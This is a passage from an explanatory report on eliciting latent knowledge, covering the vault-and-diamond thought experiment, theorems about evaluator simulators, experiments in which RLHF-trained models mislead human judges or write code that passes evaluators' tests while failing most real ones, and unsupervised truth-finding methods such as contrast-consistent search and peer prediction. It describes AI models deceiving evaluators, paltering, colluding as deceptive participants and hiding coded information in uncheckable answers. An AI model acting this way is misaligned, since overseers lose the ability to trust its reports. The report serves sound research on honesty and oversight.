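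Most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnick, though Putnam's argument still has able defenders. Putnam himself eventually gave it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes a 2015 essay in which he accepted that a statement in our best theory might be false even if we can't verify that it is. He wrote that the paper in which he had attacked this idea "was wrong".

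Lewis's reply settles what the owners' question means, but it doesn't ensure that the reporter uses the right dictionary. The causal history of the word "diamond" connects it to diamonds, but the training process receives only the grades. If developers add more graded answers, including answers to "Are you using the right dictionary?", the reporter can reinterpret those too. So developers have to constrain the dictionary itself.

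Researchers could, for example, train the reporter to match what experts find when they study particular parts of the prediction model. They could also track when each internal concept first appeared during training, as historians trace the name "Neptune" to the astronomers who named the planet. The reporter would still copy any mistakes the experts consistently make, and researchers can't yet interpret whole models this way.

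### A target nobody can measure

Suppose developers want to know which of two versions of a model gives more true answers to uncheckable questions. They can't count the true answers, so in practice they will choose the version that does better on some test they can run. The test may therefore seem to be their real target.

Researchers can still estimate how often a model is wrong. They can withhold known answers from the graders in an experiment, or wait for evidence that nobody has yet. Contradictions give a minimum number of errors without any answer key. If a model says "yes" both to "Is the diamond in the vault?" and to "Is the diamond somewhere outside the vault?" in 120 cases out of 1,000, at least 120 of its answers are false. None of these methods gives the overall error rate, and results from questions somebody can check may not carry over to those nobody can.

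The objection also applies to two of the rival targets, since nobody can directly observe a model's beliefs or consult an idealized evaluator. Only the real evaluator's verdict is easy to measure, and owners who relied on it in the theft case would have done nothing.

Even an unmeasured target affects what developers do when new evidence turns up. Suppose someone finds the diamond in the shaft a year later. The model's answer, "on the pedestal", was an error if the target was the truth, and the developers should find out what caused it. If the target was the evaluator's verdict, the model did what it was supposed to do.

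### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, defines truthfulness in a way that is close to the belief target. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), being truthful means that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which this report calls honesty. Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated, which means basing its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. This applies even when the evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, so the aim isn't to agree with an authority.

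Anthropic also says that honesty partly means "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". It therefore wants Claude's reports to match its beliefs and its beliefs to follow the truth. In the theft case, Claude should say that the thief probably has the diamond, and how sure it is.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users and developers can override only with explicit instructions. It says the Model Spec is a target for future behavior as well as a description of current behavior, and that its released models don't yet fully match it. It also says that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle every decision.

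The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example in which a user asks about a fact they can't check. A model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and the user asks whether the instructions mention that word. Under the spec, the model should decline to answer, because "yes" would reveal confidential information and "no" would be a lie. OpenAI permits untruthful answers only as a last resort, for instance when even a refusal would reveal protected information.

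In this example the developers can read the instructions, so they can grade the answer even though the user can't. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, including its defaults on honesty and factual accuracy. Such tests can detect a lie about "delve", but not a false answer that nobody can recognize as false.

Both companies are stating intentions, which are weak evidence of what their models learn. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A reporter that had learned to predict the vault owners' verdicts would behave this way.

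## Why correct feedback can still teach a model to match the evaluator

Even if the vault's owners grade their reporter only on cases they fully understand, so that every grade is correct, the reporter may learn to predict their verdicts instead of reporting honestly.

### The translator and the simulator

A translator looks up what the prediction model has inferred about the diamond and puts it into the owners' words. A simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it a human simulator, but "evaluator simulator" is a better general name because a program can also do the grading.

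In the example, the training cases come from a weak AI that operates the vault clumsily. If it tampers with the camera, anyone can see the tampering in the video, so both reporters output "the diamond is gone". Later, a stronger AI tampers without leaving any visible sign. The translator still outputs "the diamond is gone", but the simulator outputs "the diamond is safe".

Any grading mistakes favor the simulator, which copies them. Without mistakes, the two reporters tie.

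Adding cases that fool the owners but whose answers somebody else knows may not break the tie. Suppose that people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and that a trusted person deliberately tampers with the vault by exploiting number 9 and records what happened. A colleague who watches the video and checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, and so will a simulator of that colleague. But a simulator of a more careful person, who checks all 100, will get the case right. That simulator will still be fooled when the AI exploits a property of transistors that no human knows about.

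AI assistants could teach people about the transistors, but training assistants that can explain everything the vault's AI has learned may take far more computing power than training that AI did. The simulator would then imitate the best-informed people the developers could train with the computing power they have. Better data still helps, because the reporters then give different answers only in harder cases.

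Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a possible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Penalties and the prize contest

When two reporters tie, developers can penalize a feature that only the simulator should have. They might choose complexity, because a simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But a translator has to connect human words to the prediction model's internal activity, and those connections may become more complicated as the prediction model grows, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size. If they do, the penalty would favor the simulator once the prediction model is large enough.

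Developers could also penalize a reporter for waiting until the prediction model has nearly finished its work, but this would not always favor the translator over the simulator. The translator can answer once the model has worked out where the diamond is, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. However, a robber might first disable the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, the owners are certain to think the diamond is safe, so the simulator can answer before the model has worked out whether the robber takes it.

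In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas for "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples published so far, and the judges then described new ones. The table gives some of the main ideas.

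| Proposal | Why it might favor a translator | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that change when the prediction model's internal state changes | Two plans can produce the same video when only one of them keeps the diamond safe, and a simulator answers the same for both | A simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers and choose among stories that fit the video |
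| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the prediction model's internal state | True answers contain useful information about that state | The reporter can hide a code in answers that people can't check, such as claims about the far side of the moon |
| Penalize sudden changes in the answers | If a thief puts up a fake screen slightly faster each time, a simulator's answer flips when the camera stops catching it | The internal state may work like sentences, where adding "not" changes everything, so honest answers would also jump |
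| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | Compression might remove what a simulator needs to predict people's beliefs | The shortest summary that answers people's questions may be a summary of what they would believe |
| Change the internal state until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | A translator's answers should change together, as the facts would | A simulator can detect the interference and answer as a person would about the imagined situation |
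| Start with a simple prediction model and update the reporter in small steps | An honest reporter might need only small changes to stay honest | If the prediction model acquires a new way of predicting, adding a simulator for it may be the smaller change |

Most of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler or faster than the translator. Nobody knows whether that is true of real models, and if the translator is simpler, ordinary training might produce it without any penalty. Some of the counterexamples also need other assumptions. The compression example, for instance, requires a reporter that can feasibly compute the summary, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that any could. Before the contest, Christiano gave about even odds that some method works in every case.

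### The missing arrow

Friedl and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in 2026, using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show facts about the world as circles, a model's decisions as squares and its score as a diamond. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the model has that information when it decides.

In their weather example, Y is whether the sun was shining, M is the set of measurements in the weather report, Q is the question, D is the model's answer and U is the score. The arrows are:

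- Y → M, because sunshine affects the measurements.
- M → D and Q → D, because the model sees the report and the question.
- M → U, Q → U and D → U, because developers compute the score from the report, the question and the answer.

There is no arrow from Y to U, because the developers have no record of the sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a way of answering to every possible change in conditions. A robustly capable agent always answers in the way that has the highest expected score. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", but the developers grade answers against another station's readings. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

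An answer D = y is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if the agent considers no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes), for every possible value ŷ

Here P_A is probability according to the agent's own picture of the world. An agent is honest only if all its answers are honest under all conditions.

A soccer referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes trust them and repeat a mistaken offside call. He is honest but not truthful, because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes. He is also honest, but he had the information he needed and misjudged it.

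Truthfulness and honesty coincide when neither problem arises. What the agent observes must settle the question, so that someone with a correct picture of the world would give the true answer a probability of 1. The agent must also be capable enough. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says roughly that an agent can score nearly as well as possible under every change in conditions only if it has learned nearly correct causes and probabilities. If its expected score always falls short of the maximum by less than δ, then for some constant c it gives the true answer a probability of at least

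1 − cδ

When cδ is less than one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so honesty and truthfulness require the same answers. For example, if c were 10 and δ were 0.02, the agent would assign the true answer a probability of at least 80%.

The theorem covers almost all environments in which the answer affects nothing except the score and the best answer depends on the state of the world. Its condition on the evidence is strict, since even very strong evidence usually leaves some doubt. Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the evidence doesn't meet that condition. For example, if an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls and he is paid for each correct one, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

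### A code reviewer with a blind spot

The vault's owners have no infallible way to review the model's answers, so Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator gives its best guess about Y from what it can see, and the model scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

Their example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. To put numbers on it, suppose 20 of 1,000 training programs contain a kind of bug the engineer always misses, and she grades the rest correctly. An honest model that can spot every bug scores 980 because she marks it wrong on those 20 programs, while a model that has learned to judge them as she does scores 1,000.

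This illustrates the first main theorem, which is that every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluator simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

Random labeling errors don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of programs at random, a model that sees a bug can expect her to say "incorrect" 95% of the time, so the honest answer still scores best. But if she overlooks a particular kind of bug 80% of the time, the model earns a point 80% of the time by calling programs with that bug "correct".

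The proof is short because the agent that best predicts the verdict gets the highest score. It establishes dishonesty only where the likely verdict differs from the likely truth, but by definition a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest. A model that copied the engineer's blind spot would therefore count as dishonest, even though it could be honest about every other bug.

Now suppose the developers remove the 20 troublesome programs. The engineer grades the remaining 980 perfectly, and both models score 980. After training, the models review 100 programs with bugs that she can't detect. The honest model calls all of them incorrect, and the simulator calls all of them correct.

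The second main theorem covers this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluator simulator. The proof runs:

1. Consider two goals, giving the most probable true answer and giving the evaluator's answer.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
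3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer perfectly under all conditions therefore gets the highest possible training score.
4. The training strategy is indifferent, so for all the developers know, it may produce any agent with the highest possible score.
5. It may therefore produce this one, which gives false answers wherever the evaluator would make a mistake.

### "May" is not "will"

The second theorem gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, so it is consistent with this happening nearly every time or once in a million runs. The "may" in its conclusion comes directly from the definition of indifference in step 4, which makes the theorem less surprising than the title *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests. It is mainly useful for identifying which assumption a successful method has to break.

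Friedl and colleagues overstate their result when they summarize it as ruling out any strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior and is certain to produce an honest agent. Training that uses only graded answers might still tend to find simpler models. If the honest model is simpler, such training favors it and so isn't indifferent, even though the scores depend only on behavior.

Developers could avoid the theorem's premise by favoring simple reporters, choosing an architecture that makes it hard to simulate a person, or inspecting a reporter's internal workings and rejecting it if it relies only on the video. Many of the contest proposals tried to do this. The theorem doesn't show that they fail, so the case against them still depends on the counterexamples. A method that only makes simulators rarer leaves it possible for training to produce one, but developers would be very happy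 with one simulator in a million runs. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use no graded answers.

The theorems make the problem look easier than it is in one respect, because they assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and share a language for them. This leaves out the translator's hardest task, which is connecting human words to an unfamiliar internal picture of the world. On the other hand, no real model is robustly capable in the sense the theorems require, so a model may be honest about some bugs simply because it never learned that its evaluator overlooks them.

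### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers may also be able to learn from mistaken feedback if they know what the evaluator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because they thought it was grasping it. Developers who know this can treat the approval as evidence that people wanted the hand to grasp the ball rather than hover in front of it.

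In their theory, an evaluator cares about certain features of what an AI does, and gives each one a positive or negative weight:

- True value = the sum, over all features, of weight × how strongly the feature is present.
- Rating = the sum, over all features, of weight × how strongly the evaluator *believes* it is present.

If developers know both the real features and the believed ones, they can try to work out the weights from the ratings and then calculate the true values. This can fail because different weights may produce exactly the same ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity is

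Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ V)

V is the set of weights that the developers consider possible. The set ker(ℰ) contains the weights that would give every example a rating of zero, so adding them to the true weights would not change the evaluator's feedback. Λ converts weights into the true values of the AI's possible actions. If the result is zero, the feedback determines those values completely.

Their code example shows how ambiguity arises. An engineer cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether a program is valid. She rates four programs, one of which has a vulnerability she doesn't notice, so she believes that none of them has one. Her ratings therefore contain no information about how she feels about vulnerabilities. They are as consistent with a strong liking as with a strong dislike, and a model trained on the wrong interpretation would write insecure code on purpose.

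Adding one program with a vulnerability she notices removes the ambiguity. Suppose she believes the program whose vulnerability she missed is valid and has none of the other features, and she gives it 2 points. Validity is then worth 2. She gives −3 to the new program, which is equally valid but has a vulnerability she can see, so a vulnerability is worth −5. The program she rated 2 also has a vulnerability, so it is really worth −3 to her.

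The first theorem no longer applies to this method, because the score doesn't depend on matching the engineer's verdict. But to make the correction, somebody has to know that the program contains the vulnerability she missed. The method recovers what the evaluator wants but doesn't show how to check whether the AI has provided it.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a rougher description is enough if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this rougher description from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested this. If the model represents the vulnerability in a form people can't read, developers still need a way to translate it.

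### Experiments on training for approval

The first theorem matters in practice only if people's mistakes are predictable, and some clearly are. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to check GPT-4's answers by researching them online. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Afterward they were more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a separate study, people who read arguments for both possible answers judged more accurately when the model was wrong, but the method gave no overall advantage. Neither study trained a model on people's judgments.

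The best-known training experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Both were small, with seven billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they found that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

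The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten. They approved more of the answers from after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
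|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

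Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never received the passages. When Chandna and her co-authors repeated the training with the general reward model, the reading model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

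The researchers then used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full text, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human-judge tests, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment. The programming experiment had milder faults. The software cut off roughly a third of the problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

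Wen and colleagues' reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run training on human feedback. The results fit the theory, since a reward model without access to the passage can reward only how an argument sounds. But the reading model usually wasn't given the relevant text either, so the results don't show that it could identify the right answer and gave another. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that we can learn much from this experiment about how often ordinary training has that effect.

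*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence from a task in which people made decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace. Training on human feedback encouraged several kinds of misleading speech, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements), though vague "weasel words" became less misleading. Unverified claims and paltering harmed people's decisions about equally before training, but paltering did more harm afterwards. Paltering is especially hard for graders to catch by checking each sentence for truth, because every sentence would pass.

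However, training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a misaligned model to imitate persuasive examples increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but a later stage of preference training added nothing measurable (−0.01). The experiment measured changes in attitude, so it doesn't show whether preference training would have made people accept more wrong answers.

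## Training for truth without an answer key

Developers who can't check an answer can still check how it relates to other answers, such as whether it contradicts the model's other answers or whether another model would have predicted it. Several methods train models on such relations, in the hope that true answers fit together better than false ones. Most use no graded answers, so the theorems about evaluator simulators don't apply to them. But each method optimizes something other than truth, and the last column of the table gives an example of what else could score equally well.

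| Method | What goes in | What the method optimizes | What comes out | What else could score as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Easy questions with correct answers | Accuracy on the easy questions | A model that people also use on hard questions | Whatever the evaluator would accept |
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes-or-no questions and a model's internal activity | Confident probabilities for "yes" and "no" that add up to 1 | A probe that sorts questions into two groups | Any other two-way division of the questions |
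| Internal coherence maximization | Unlabeled statements and a pretrained model | Labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't conflict | True-or-false labels to train on | Any other concept that comes easily to the model |
| Peer prediction | Several models' answers to one question | How much each answer helps to predict the others | A ranking of the answers to train on | Mistakes that the models share |

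### From easy questions to hard ones

The vault's owners hoped that honesty on easy cases would carry over to hard ones, a form of easy-to-hard generalization. But an evaluator simulator also passes the easy cases. Researchers have mostly studied instead whether a model that learns from easy questions gets better at hard ones at all.

Their results conflict. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, list one study in which training on easy questions prepared models for hard ones almost as well as training on hard ones did. In another, the hardest examples worked best. Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble came from relying on people to say which questions are hard. They took the results of thousands of language models on six standard tests instead, and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational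 testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between the two numbers matters. The researchers sorted each test's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other groups. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the two groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

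These models learned by imitating correct answers, which may be part of the reason. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 of the simpler planning problems in a set. They improved on the harder problems with every training method except plain imitation, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best.

Kordi and colleagues also found that a question's difficulty for language models is largely unrelated to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Graders therefore can't assume that questions they find easy to check are also easy for the model. These experiments didn't measure the gap between cases people can check and cases they can't, which is the gap that matters for the vault.

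### A probe that treats "yes" and "no" as opposites

A statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2022 this simple fact became the basis of a method for finding out what a model has internally registered as true, without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search. It works as follows:

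1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal activity for each text.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the trace of the final word itself.
4. Train a probe that turns the remaining activity into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.

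The training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part penalizes answering 0.5 to everything, which the first part alone would allow. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy didn't fall. This is decent evidence that the model still contained the information when its answers got worse.

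The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues picked the labeling with the higher accuracy, which required the answer key. They also describe how to choose without it in principle, using statements joined by "and", which can't be true more often than their parts.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a deeper problem. A probe can have a perfect loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is [h − h]² = 0. The second part is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

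This proves only that such probes exist. The features that stand out in the model's activity determine which probe the training finds, so Farquhar and colleagues tried making other features stand out. They used prompts about the sentiment of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to chance, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

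No real data set would look like that, so they also tried describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result matters more for the vault. If Alice believes the diamond is safe, she denies that it is missing, so her opinions are as consistent under negation as the truth is.

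### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization asks for much more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and a collection of unlabeled statements. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier experiment on training for approval.) They search for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

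score = α × Σ log P(label of statement i | statement i and all the other labeled statements) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. Suppose someone has labeled "honesty is more harmless than lying" true. Given that label, a model will predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. Labeling the first true and the second false would lower the score.

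The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true". The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this, using simple rules such as "two different answers to the same problem can't both be right". The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradiction this causes, and usually keeps the change only if the score goes up. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels.

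| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or an answer key | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

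The third row compares the method with ordinary human judgments, which it beat. The fourth row is the closest to the problem of weak evaluators, because five people who tried to identify bloggers' gender were right only about 60% of the time. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check answers that the human labelers mostly couldn't work out.

The second row is also encouraging, because popular misconceptions rarely fitted the model's other labels better than the truth did, even though so many people repeat them. However, people have already exposed these misconceptions, and the internet is full of corrections. A model would have no corrections to learn from if nobody had noticed the mistake.

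Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They counted poems that mention the sun as better, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. The method finds concepts that the model already uses readily, so it can work only if the concept the researchers want is among them.

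*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and this failure. The most coherent behavior is the one the pretrained model can describe most briefly, so maximizing coherence favors hypotheses that are simple for that model. If truth is the simplest hypothesis that fits all the labels together, the method will find it. But "what a sensible person watching the video would say" might be simpler, particularly for a model trained on human writing.

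### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Economists designed peer prediction for paying people to answer questions when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

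log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

and its total score adds this up over all the participants and experts. If seeing its answer raises the expert's estimate from 2% to 8%, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. If the estimate drops from 2% to 1%, it loses about 0.69.

The idea is that better-informed answers are more useful for predicting other answers. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't easily guess the solution. The expert that makes the predictions doesn't need to judge which answer is right, so it can be a much weaker model.

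The main experiment used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favor the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's ratings restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the correct answers to the 37,079 questions only to measure accuracy.

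The method also did well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues think a small expert does better because it can't solve the question itself and has to rely on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

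That advantage holds only for small experts, though. The correlation between peer prediction scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. Peer prediction with the larger expert slightly favored wrong answers, so developers would have to know beforehand which expert to use.

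The method's first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same probabilities for what each participant privately thinks. Under that assumption, a participant maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly if everyone else does, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. A second theorem allows different starting probabilities, but its guarantee is only approximate. It also requires a large number of participants and experts from the same population, with bounded disagreements between them.

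Neither theorem covers participants that deceive together. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The guarantee also allows other strategies to tie with honesty. The expected score depends only on how much information the answers give about one another, so if every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts took the swap into account, everyone's expected score would stay the same. The theorems also cover only whether participants report what they believe, not whether those beliefs are true. If several models have learned from the same tampered footage and all believe the diamond is safe, "the diamond is safe" is an honest answer that predicts the others'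 answers very well, even if it is false.

The results vary by subject, possibly because shared knowledge does too. Across models and topics, average scores correlated with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

### Professors, politics and rare attacks

The data in most of these experiments were convenient in ways that real data may not be. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these conveniences one at a time. They tested contrast-consistent search, a similar probe that takes the direction along which the activity for "yes" and "no" differs most, and bootstrapping, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. Bootstrapping is related to internal coherence maximization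 but needs less compute. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

First they gave the models something more noticeable than truth. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. A respected person's opinion seems to be more salient to language models than odd punctuation.

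The result was starker for political statements. The prompt was about factual correctness, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. A developer reading only the prompt would not have known that the labels matched a different property.

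Next they made the training data unbalanced, because someone looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. The methods had to rate harmless sequences of commands above malicious ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, only one result exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the imbalance did not affect it because it had never used those examples. On an 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that contrast-consistent search reached with balanced data.

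The effect of imbalance was hard to predict. On mathematics problems, both kinds of unsupervised probe got much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all were incorrect, the probes did at least as well as with balanced data, even though subtracting the averages should have removed most of the information about truth in both cases.

The last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims something in between. Some philosophers think such claims have no true answer and others think they do, but either way a model that can't settle them shouldn't be confident. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

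relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, and P is the set for the political claims. Var is the variance, or spread, of a set of scores, and μ is the average. If the two sets have the same average, and variances of 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the method treats both kinds of claim alike, relative confidence is 50%.

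Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well (above 0.8). The methods assigned roughly the same confidence to claims about gun rights as to arithmetic. A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did well, so the model's activations did contain the distinction. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat artificial because the two kinds of text look so different. Contrast-consistent search, for example, separated them by source.

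They tried two remedies. One was to combine up to 256 probes, assuming that at least one would track truth. In the simplest version, they added probes one at a time and had each new probe label the training examples. If its labels matched those of the combination so far on more than half of the examples, they added it unchanged. Otherwise, they reversed its answers first. The other was to mix supervision with consistency, either by adding the loss on easy labeled questions to the loss of contrast-consistent search or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions.

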